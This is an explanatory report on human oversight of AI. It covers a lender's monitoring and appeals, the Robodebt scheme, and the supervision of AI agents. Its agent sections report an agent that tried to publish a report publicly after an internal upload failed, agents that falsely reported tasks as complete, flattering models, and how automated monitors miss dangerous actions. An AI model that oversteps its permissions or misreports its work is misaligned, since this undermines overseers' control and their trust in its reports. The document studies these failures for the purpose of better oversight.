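### Which findings call for action

A finding can trigger action if it identifies a specific harmful reply or a change larger than a limit the lender set beforehand. Most value profiles only describe a model or suggest what to investigate.

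| Finding | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| "Helpfulness" is the most common value | No action, because it only describes the chatbot |
| Replies are warmer in Hindi than in Russian | Checking whether the advice itself differs |
| After an update, warnings about debt fall below the lender's limit | Pausing the update while someone reads a sample of replies |
| Several conversations carry the label "deception" | Investigating how the chatbot came to give those replies |
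| A reply tells a customer to conceal a debt | Correcting the advice and fixing the cause |
| The model weighs considerations poorly in test dilemmas | Restricting the chatbot to simpler questions until it improves |

Even a serious label may be weak evidence about the person in the conversation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), on signs of possible psychological harm in chatbot conversations, cautions that detecting a risk factor isn't evidence that a particular user came to harm. It advises against using such detections to judge specific users or conversations. The lender could use the detections to choose which of the chatbot's behaviours to test, but not to judge a customer vulnerable and refuse them a loan.

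Privacy protections also make it harder for the lender to correct bad advice. If it sees only grouped results, it may learn that the chatbot told customers to conceal debts, but not which customers. It could add a button that lets customers report a reply and agree to have a person read the conversation, but customers who didn't realise the advice was bad wouldn't use it.

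## Acting on moral concerns: reviewers, complaints and appeals

A fairness monitor can detect a 7-point gap in approval rates, and a search of chatbot replies can find advice to hide a debt. Someone then has to decide whether anyone was wronged and what to do about it. That takes moral judgment, information that no monitor collects, and an organisation where problems are reported to someone who can act on them.

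### Practising moral judgment

In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) propose training overseers through moral exercises, structured activities in which a group reflects on the ethics of a concrete AI system. They think most writing on oversight treats it as a procedure and neglects the overseer's own sense of responsibility. They model the exercises on how early monastic communities made decisions together. Participants examine their own beliefs, listen closely to one another and work out what general values require in a particular case, without being taught a theory of right and wrong.

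A full exercise has four main steps:

1. Each person writes down the system's risks and some ways to reduce them, then picks the risk and the recommendation that seem most important.
2. Sitting in a circle, participants read out what they wrote without explaining it, while the others copy it down as faithfully as they can.
3. Each person picks one recommendation that came from someone else.
4. Small groups choose the two recommendations with the most agreement and write a third, which can combine several ideas or rescue an unusual one.

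Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilot studies in 2024. In the first, 13 employees of an Italian digital services company spent four hours on an exercise about a virtual assistant the company was testing, which used internal documents to answer questions. They worried that the assistant would give outdated answers, that colleagues would talk to each other less, and that people would hold back questions because they felt watched. They largely agreed that a committee from several disciplines should monitor the assistant's quality, and the company used a report of the results to develop it further. In a questionnaire, participants rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection.

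The other two pilots lasted 90 minutes each and left out the small groups. Twenty people at a research workshop in Germany considered a fictional university's AI tutor. They tended to write stock phrases such as "checking for bias", perhaps because the tool would never affect them. Fifteen students at a German university considered a chatbot that offered academic guidance and emotional support. They wanted it to protect their data and to be a first point of contact, not a replacement for people. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as privacy. The student may have learned from the others or just been outnumbered. Some people at the research workshop worried that the exercise could lose minority views in this way.

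The pilots show that people take the exercise seriously and can produce usable recommendations, but not that anyone oversaw an AI system better afterwards, because Crafa and Scantamburlo had no comparison group and didn't measure later performance. They also moderated the sessions whose results they analysed. At the company, some participants felt that reading in turn gave everyone an equal voice, but others were uneasy that their superiors were present.

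Some participants asked what makes the resulting recommendations morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo reply that moral decisions can hardly be sorted into correct and incorrect, but that people can judge the quality of the process. This only partly answers the question, because a group of loan officers could listen carefully to one another and still agree to refuse every bereaved applicant. The lender could at least test whether the exercise changes what officers notice, by giving the same 30 refusals to officers who had done the exercise and officers who hadn't, and comparing which ones each group raised as unfair.

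### Complaints and the people who don't complain

Automated monitors check what someone thought to measure, using data the organisation already has. A complaint can reveal facts that the organisation did not measure or record. For example, a refused loan applicant might explain that the online form had no space for a second employer, or that they sent no death certificate because the funeral was that week. An appeal against the decision also forces someone at the lender to look at the case again. *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* proposes that oversight itself could serve as a form of contestation as well as supervision.

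But complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is. Suppose the lender's system wrongly refuses 50 office workers and 50 seasonal workers in a month. If 20% of the office workers and 4% of the seasonal workers complain, the lender receives ten complaints from the first group and two from the second. A manager who only counted complaints would conclude that office workers had the bigger problem. Seasonal workers might complain less because they work long days, write the language poorly or expect nobody to listen. People who wrongly get a loan they can't afford also have little reason to complain until they miss a payment.

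The lender can partly correct for this by phoning 100 randomly chosen refused applicants each month and asking whether the decision overlooked anything important. Some won't answer, and they may differ from those who do. Complainants can also be mistaken or dishonest, so the lender should treat a complaint as a reason to investigate. A single complaint can reveal a fault that affects hundreds of people.

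### How warnings about Robodebt changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a well-documented case of officials continuing despite accurate warnings. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the scheme took a benefit recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

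Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The government demanded money back unless the person could show that the figure was wrong. Robodebt treated unemployment as steady work, which was the opposite of the lender's system's mistake of treating a farm worker's winter gap as unemployment.

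The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services had the expertise in welfare law. The table traces the main warnings inside government, based on the summary by Australia's Attorney-General's Department (2023) of the Royal Commission's report.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A Social Services lawyer advised that averaged debts might not comply with the law, and an analysis found that just over 95% of them differed from debts calculated by hand | Human Services kept developing the plan |
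| January 2015 | Social Services advised strongly against the plan | Officials removed explicit mention of averaging from the proposal, and a cabinet committee approved it in March |
| Mid-2015 | In a trial, about 60% of recipients didn't respond, far more than planners had assumed | Staff drafted a briefing for the head of Human Services but didn't send it |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, a help desk and her directors that the process missed important information, then emailed the department's head | The head didn't engage with her concerns |
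| January 2017 | The acting head asked for legal advice on averaging | The head returned and stopped the work |
| Early 2017 | Complaints and press criticism surged | The minister made the system easier to use, but also used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism |
| Early 2017 | The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry | Officials misled the ombudsman, who concluded in April that the scheme was lawful |

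The government stopped using the scheme in this form only after its own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke the law. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

Appeals should have ended the scheme much sooner. From 2016, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaged debts. According to a minister in the next government, quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the tribunal found averaging wrong in 424 cases, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) notes that the tribunal's first-level decisions weren't public, but decisions on a further appeal would have been. One person could therefore win while others in the same position kept receiving demands and had no way to learn of the ruling.

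Officials treated even deaths as individual cases. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the minister knew by July 2017 that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. Neither department responded by substantively reviewing how the scheme raised debts.

The warnings also tended to reach people who had promised savings and stood to lose by passing on bad news. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had acted corruptly, one by misleading Social Services about averaging in 2015 and the other by misleading the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corruption, including the head of Human Services and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to cabinet. Dishonesty was only part of the problem, as the commission lists ignorance of welfare law, a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure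 from above among the causes of the first official's conduct.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. An earlier briefing had told him that the plan needed new legislation, but the later proposal indicated that it didn't. The Royal Commission concluded that he should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replies that this was one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio, and that committee members had time to read only summaries. If so, cabinet's approval was itself only a nominal review of the most important point, whether the plan needed new legislation. The commission suggests attaching an independent written legal opinion to every proposal of this kind, a safeguard that doesn't depend on a busy minister noticing a contradiction.

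### The people around the system

In Robodebt, the people who understood the law, the people who built the process and the people who received the debts rarely managed to correct one another. This fits the argument in *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) that the quality of oversight depends less on the link between one person and a machine than on relationships among the people around the machine. Banks identifies three that matter: among the professionals who use a system, between those professionals and its developers, and between the professionals and the people their decisions affect.

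The argument starts from research by Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law arises through interaction and is not only an individual trait. If so, a loan officer's ability to spot a bad decision depends partly on talking to colleagues. Banks expects AI to reduce these conversations, because a precise-looking score or a fluent answer makes a second opinion seem unnecessary. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Someone used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to accept.

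Professionals and developers also need each other's knowledge. Officers who know how seasonal contracts work can help correct the training data and monitor the model, while its developers can explain what it does not take into account.

Banks's essay is a theoretical argument that doesn't test whether teams that talk more catch more errors, and the study of flattering models didn't examine professional overseers. Relationships can also spread mistakes. In 2015 the Social Services official who later misled the ombudsman accepted Human Services' assurances that it wouldn't use averaging, without checking. Still, the account identifies a problem that testing officers individually would miss. If three officers each handle one complaint about seasonal pay perfectly but never discuss them with each other, the lender still won't discover the pattern.

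### From an alarm to a remedy

Suppose the lender's fairness monitor raises an alarm about the 7-point gap between groups A and B. In the same month, a farm worker, a hotel cleaner and a school cook complain about being refused loans. All three are paid for only part of the year. Under the lender's rules, both alarms and complaints go to Ines Roth, the head of customer outcomes. She has the authority to suspend the system and, unlike the sales managers, earns no bonus for loan volume.

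Roth first looks for people who had the same problem but didn't complain. Of the applicants refused that month, 300 had been paid in fewer than 12 months of the year, 220 in group B and 80 in group A. Two officers read 60 of their files, chosen at random. In 15, the refusal was wrong under the lender's criteria, because the system had misread a gap in pay. In another 12, the refusal followed the criteria but seems unfair, because the criteria require a year with one employer and many seasonal workers change employers every season.

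If the sample is typical, the 300 files contain about 75 errors, but because only 60 files were read, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 110. Three complaints may therefore represent 75 wrong refusals and another 60 questionable ones. If the errors are spread evenly across the files, correcting them would reduce the gap between the groups only from 7 points to about 6. Roth has found a real wrong, but most of the gap must have other causes, so she keeps investigating it.

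She has four main options, which she can combine.

| Option | What it would mean here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cases | Reopen all 300 refusals, including the three complaints | Next month's applicants face the same mistakes |
| Change a threshold | Have officers review refusals with a lower estimated chance of error | The system may be confident about the contracts it misreads, so they could still escape review |
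| Suspend the system | Stop automatic refusals of people paid for part of the year and let officers decide | Reading 300 files takes 50 hours a month, and the officers have only 43 to spare |
| Revise the requirement | Accept two years of similar annual income instead of a year with one employer | It takes longer, and more borrowers might default |

Roth stops the automatic refusals that day, because each further week would harm more applicants. She cuts the monthly random audit from 300 files to 286 to make up the missing seven hours. She brings in temporary staff to reopen the old refusals and asks the provider to correct how the system reads gaps in pay. She does not change the review threshold. Only the lender's credit committee can change the employment rule, so she sends the committee the 12 questionable files with a proposal and a deadline.

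Her written decision gives her name, her reasons and a date two months later for checking whether the errors have stopped. She would have had to write the same kind of record if she had decided to do nothing. This matters because some of the Robodebt warnings lapsed without anyone openly rejecting them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that when officials leave legal advice in draft, they record that decision and their reasons within three months. It also recommended a system for alerting senior staff to significant tribunal rulings, which is the job Roth does for complaints.

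### Who should have a say?

The credit committee could decide on the employment rule by itself, but seasonal workers know things it doesn't. They could explain within minutes that changing farms every year is normal and doesn't make their income unreliable. A judge in the Robodebt litigation, quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, similarly said that ministers and senior officials should have found it obvious that many welfare recipients don't earn a constant income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed, among other remedies, consulting advocacy groups before changing the welfare system, creating better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and having senior officials spend time in frontline roles.

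People also have a claim to be heard about rules that govern them, even if they tell the lender nothing new. That claim doesn't entitle refused applicants to decide alone. They might favour looser lending than is good for borrowers who would default, and the few with time to join a panel may not speak for the rest. The lender could invite borrowers who fell into arrears as well as people it refused, and pay them for their time. It could run the discussion as a moral exercise. Collecting the written recommendations anonymously, as one participant in the company pilot suggested, would mean that nobody has to contradict a manager in public.

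A sceptic can object that participation is as easy to fake as review, and Robodebt supports the objection. The Australian Council of Social Service, an advocacy group, was right and had access to the minister, but it had no power over the decision. Its head raised problems with the minister directly in early 2017. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the minister took steps on some practical problems but did nothing about averaging or about making recipients disprove their debts.

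An applicant panel therefore needs much the same things as an effective overseer. Its members have to see the evidence, including the 12 questionable files with names removed, before the committee decides. They also need some power over the result. A veto would give control to people who aren't accountable for the lender's losses, but the panel could have the right to delay a rule for a month and to receive a written reply to each recommendation. The lender can then look for decisions that changed because of the panel. As with override rates, counting the changes isn't enough, and someone has to check whether they made applicants better off.

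## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

An officer can check one of the lender's loan decisions by opening the file. An AI agent may take dozens of actions to finish a single task, and harm can come from one action or from their combined effect. Suppose the lender uses an agent to collect missing documents. The agent reads applications, emails applicants, files their replies and closes applications that stay incomplete. It handles 2,000 applications a month and takes about 25 actions on each, for a monthly total of about 50,000.

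If officers had to approve every action, the lender would gain little by delegating the work to the agent. At 30 seconds per action, approvals would take about 417 hours a month, more than the 360 hours the lender's three officers have between them. The agent would also have to stop and wait 25 times per application.

Reviewing monthly totals takes far less time but often comes too late. Suppose the agent closes any application whose payslip hasn't arrived within ten days. Farm workers answer slowly during the harvest, so it closes many of theirs. A month-end report shows the pattern, but by then some of them have lost the car or home they wanted to buy. Baum and colleagues see this as a structural problem for agents. Stepping in on each action removes the autonomy that made the agent worth using, and some harmful patterns become visible only after the damage.

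### How often people approve agents' requests

The most detailed published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which long asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rates to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

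A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started a task.

A test with planted errors provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

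An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The automated check also did somewhat worse on an earlier set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, where it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests, but points out that it still let through 11% of the planted commands. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes.

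Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In another Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported. By their 750th session the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News, and experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving actions in advance to stopping the agent when they object. The extra interruptions don't prove that they supervise more closely, because someone who no longer gets approval requests can object only by interrupting.

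The wording of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

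### Sorting actions by risk

An organisation can save people's attention for the actions that need it. The lender could set up its agent as follows.

1. **List the actions.** The list covers everything the agent can do with its tools, including things the lender doesn't expect it to do.
2. **Rate them.** Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly. Reach is how many people or systems it affects. Sensitivity is whether it involves private data, money or someone's rights.
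3. **Give each action a rule.** Low-risk actions run and leave a record. High-risk ones wait for approval. The agent may never take some actions at all.
4. **Apply the rule at the moment of action.** Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should decide whether an agent may act each time it calls a tool, instead of giving it broad access at the start.
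5. **Describe the effect.** A request to close an application should name the applicant, the missing document and what the applicant stands to lose.

| Action | Times a month | Risk | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an application or draft an email | 43,000 | Changes nothing outside the lender | Run and record |
| Send a standard reminder | 5,000 | Irreversible, but does little harm | Run and record, with at most three per applicant |
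| Put a document in an applicant's file | 1,500 | Private, but easy to undo | Run and record |
| Close an application | 400 | Can cost someone a home, even if the lender reopens it later | Wait for approval |
| Send documents to another company | 100 | Private and irreversible | Wait for approval |
| Delete an application or change its own permissions | 0 | Irreversible or far-reaching | Never |

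Officers would have to approve 500 actions a month instead of 50,000. At three minutes each, this would take 25 hours.

An action's name isn't always enough to determine its risk. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. Both actions were uploads, but the second would have made the report available to far more people.

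Claude Code sorts actions by risk. The agent can freely read files and edit those in the user's project, since the user can review and undo the edits. An automated check examines most other actions, and if it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where it let a dangerous action through, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up code doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

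Small actions can also add up. If the lender let the agent waive late fees of up to €30 without approval, 500 waivers could cost €15,000. The lender could cap the monthly total, but a cap is harder to enforce when several agents share the work or the harm isn't measured in money. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting combined actions to be one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

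*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends a similar sorting of actions. It also suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope with the user before they start, and keep checkpoints so that people can undo mistakes they didn't catch beforehand. Claude Code users are willing to reject plans, which supports confirming the goal and scope first because it shows that people push back when they see the whole task.

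### Why "ask me" is a weak rule

Letting people write their own rules for an AI agent doesn't necessarily protect them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those that an AI model passed on to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

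In one study, people who reviewed every action an AI assistant proposed blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. Those who wrote rules instead blocked only about 40%, although they felt just as much in control. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off most decisions until the assistant acted, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Every action involving private data in the study was an overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked no legitimate actions, but only ten of the 35 people writing rules did so.

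The study doesn't explain why people with rules approved more, and people may treat their own bank accounts differently than they acted in a simulated day with nothing at stake. Still, Yan usefully concludes that a rule limits an agent in advance only if it settles the decision. The lender should therefore decide which actions to forbid before it sends the rest to busy officers.

### Widening an agent's autonomy

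An organisation can relax an agent's rules as the agent proves reliable, an approach Utah is testing with prescription renewals. The lender might require approval for every closure until someone has contacted 300 of the affected applicants and found no wrongful closures. Even then, there could be about four wrongful closures a month.

Past approvals are poor evidence that an agent is reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If an agent gained freedom each time someone clicked "approve", the least attentive overseers would give it the most freedom.

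The lender should also expand the agent's autonomy one kind of action at a time, because an agent that sends reminders reliably may still be bad at deciding when to close an application. After a serious error or an update to the underlying model, the lender should require approvals again until it has new evidence that the agent is reliable.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the way companies now build and use agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires: "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must do their own work while judging whether each action is safe, following a changing plan and reading long records that the agent produces faster than they can check. They take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. They also get less practice as the agent does more, so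 they lose skill, as the Polish endoscopists may have done.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success and train agents on it. If tired users approve whichever plans sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident, oversimplified plans, which are even harder to scrutinise.

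Some of their remedies are the same as for loan officers, such as judging before seeing the AI's recommendation, planting errors and practising without AI. Others apply more specifically to agents:

- At an important step, the agent offers several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, or asks the overseer what assumption the approval rests on.
- The agent finishes a sensible unit of work and shows all its changes together, so that the overseer can see how they relate.
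- Someone compares the agent's summary of its work with the raw record. They can also ask it to summarise a file they have deleted, to see whether it admits that it can't.
- The organisation checks whether the agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires.
- Overseers of long tasks work in shifts, and nobody approves work that they personally benefit from.

Developers would have to build the first two, and the organisation using the agent would have to arrange the shifts. Tracking how people review is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge, and managers could misuse the data to rate staff.

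People may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer has to keep track of a plan while it is running. The Claude Code figures are evidence that people change how they supervise, but not that they catch more errors as a result. Better-trained agents may still need oversight, because their training often relies on human ratings, which become less reliable if the people giving them are worn down.

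The evidence for approval fatigue is fairly strong, especially with Anthropic's test, but the evidence for a feedback loop is much weaker, since nobody has shown that it happens in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI, including agents, is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, so it is also unclear how much the remedies would help.

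### The secretary who neglected the students

Better approval requests still can't prevent every kind of harm. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages correspondence for a professor who heads a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining unimportant requests. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the free slots, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students.

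The professor considers mentoring one of her main duties and would object to this pattern. Yet she might have approved every refusal if the agent had asked her about each separately, even with her full attention on each one. Sorting actions by risk wouldn't help either, because declining a meeting is low-risk.

Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight to deal with such cases. Before the agent starts, the person delegating the work writes a "normative agenda", which puts distal reasons such as plans, values and duties into a form the agent can follow. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here for the professor:

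- **Purposes** specify what the agent should achieve and what takes priority. It should answer routine mail quickly and protect her time for research and teaching.
- **Authorisation boundaries** specify what it may and may not do. It may decline interview requests from strangers, but may not send out unpublished manuscripts.
- **Considerations** guide it where no rule settles the matter. Students depend on her advice, so their requests deserve extra weight.
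- **Escalation triggers** specify when it must hand a matter back. It has to ask her before it declines a third student in one week.

Anticipatory oversight supplements ordinary approval, and the triggers connect the two. With the last trigger in place, the professor might hear about the problem on Tuesday instead of at the end of term.

### Specification, action and inspection

Nobody can write a complete agenda at the first attempt, so Baum and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle.

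1. **Specification.** The professor writes the agenda. Her roles supply much of it, since a supervisor has duties to students and an employee has to respect the university's confidentiality rules. Roles can also conflict, for example if a student needs urgent help on the day a report to a funder is due. She can try out a draft on simulated emails first.
2. **Action.** The agent works within the agenda. Its training should make it responsive to the agenda, and limits built into its software or the systems around it should hold even if the training fails. Without such mechanisms the agenda is only a statement of intent.
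3. **Inspection.** The professor examines what the agent did across many actions. She may discover a commitment that she had never written down, or a conflict that the agenda left open. People affected by the agent, such as the students, can object too. She then revises the agenda.

The cycle can include a quick look each evening and a broader review each term. For it to work, the software must let her state reasons that allow exceptions, and it must keep a record she can read and apply her changes without lengthy retraining.

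The cycle may reveal mistakes only after they cause harm. In Baum and colleagues' example, if the professor's first agenda doesn't mention students, she learns of the omission only after the agent has turned some away. Frequent inspection limits this kind of harm, but an agent that can do something disastrous on its first day still needs approval requirements or outright bans.

### How it fails, and who has to answer

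Anticipatory oversight can fail in four ways, and Baum and colleagues match each to the party who should answer for it.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention students | The professor |
| Translation | The software turns "students usually come first" into a rigid rule and cancels a meeting with the funder | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent sends out a manuscript although the agenda forbids it | The provider |
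| Inspection | Nobody reads the record, or nobody could make sense of it | The professor if she skipped it, the provider if the record is unusable |

Harm can also occur when everyone has done their job. Baum and colleagues hold that the professor still owes the people harmed an explanation, because she had the chance to take precautions against that type of harm. They call this strict moral answerability. She can be answerable without being to blame, since she may be able to show that the agent acted rightly or that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees and holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did.

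The professor and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm. This makes it harder for each to blame the other, but it doesn't determine who should compensate a student. The account also covers only one person supervising agents, and would need more work to cover several people sharing the role or agents that negotiate with one another.

### An illusion of control?

One objection to anticipatory oversight is that the documents it produces can make it look as if someone is in control when nobody is. An organisation could write an impressive agenda, schedule regular inspections and carry on as before.

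Baum and colleagues concede the risk but argue that their account makes the illusion easier to recognise. A real agenda includes reasons rather than just a checklist, and a real inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. The person in charge remains answerable even if all the paperwork is in order.

The reply is only partly convincing, because an organisation can write down fine reasons and ignore them. Changing the agenda would give more direct evidence. If the professor raises the priority of students and the agent goes on declining them at the same rate, the agenda isn't controlling the agent. An outsider could also ask which inspections led to a revision of the agenda. If none did in a year of thousands of actions, either the first agenda was very good or nobody was really inspecting what the agent did.

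Inspection also depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents in which some reported a task as complete when the computer's state showed that it wasn't. They suspect that current agents don't meet their requirements, and conclude that organisations should hold off using high-risk agents that can't meet them. Their argument is philosophical, and nobody has tested whether people who follow the cycle prevent more harm than people who don't.

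### Agents under EU law

The AI Act doesn't define "agent", but it still covers agents as AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does, in which field, and whose rights it affects. A customer service agent mainly has to meet transparency rules, but one that feeds into credit decisions can be high-risk. The lender's document collector could become high-risk if the lender let it judge whether applicants are creditworthy. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to begin by listing all of the agent's actions, data, connected systems and affected people, which is also the first step in sorting by risk.

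Article 14's requirement for effective oversight will apply to high-risk agents, along with the Act's other high-risk duties. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight can help meet this requirement, since people can monitor the agent through readable records and intervene by revising its agenda or halting it. Under Article 26, the deployer could be responsible for writing the agenda. But a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider and take on the extra duties of that role, and it's unclear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as such a modification.

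Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts as it runs in ways nobody can trace. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

The GDPR already applies, whatever the Act's timetable. If the lender's agent closes a farm worker's application without an officer considering it, the closure may have the same effect as an automatic refusal, and the applicant could argue that Article 22 gives them the right to have a person review the application. An officer's approval might not satisfy that right either if the closure was the fiftieth request they handled that afternoon.
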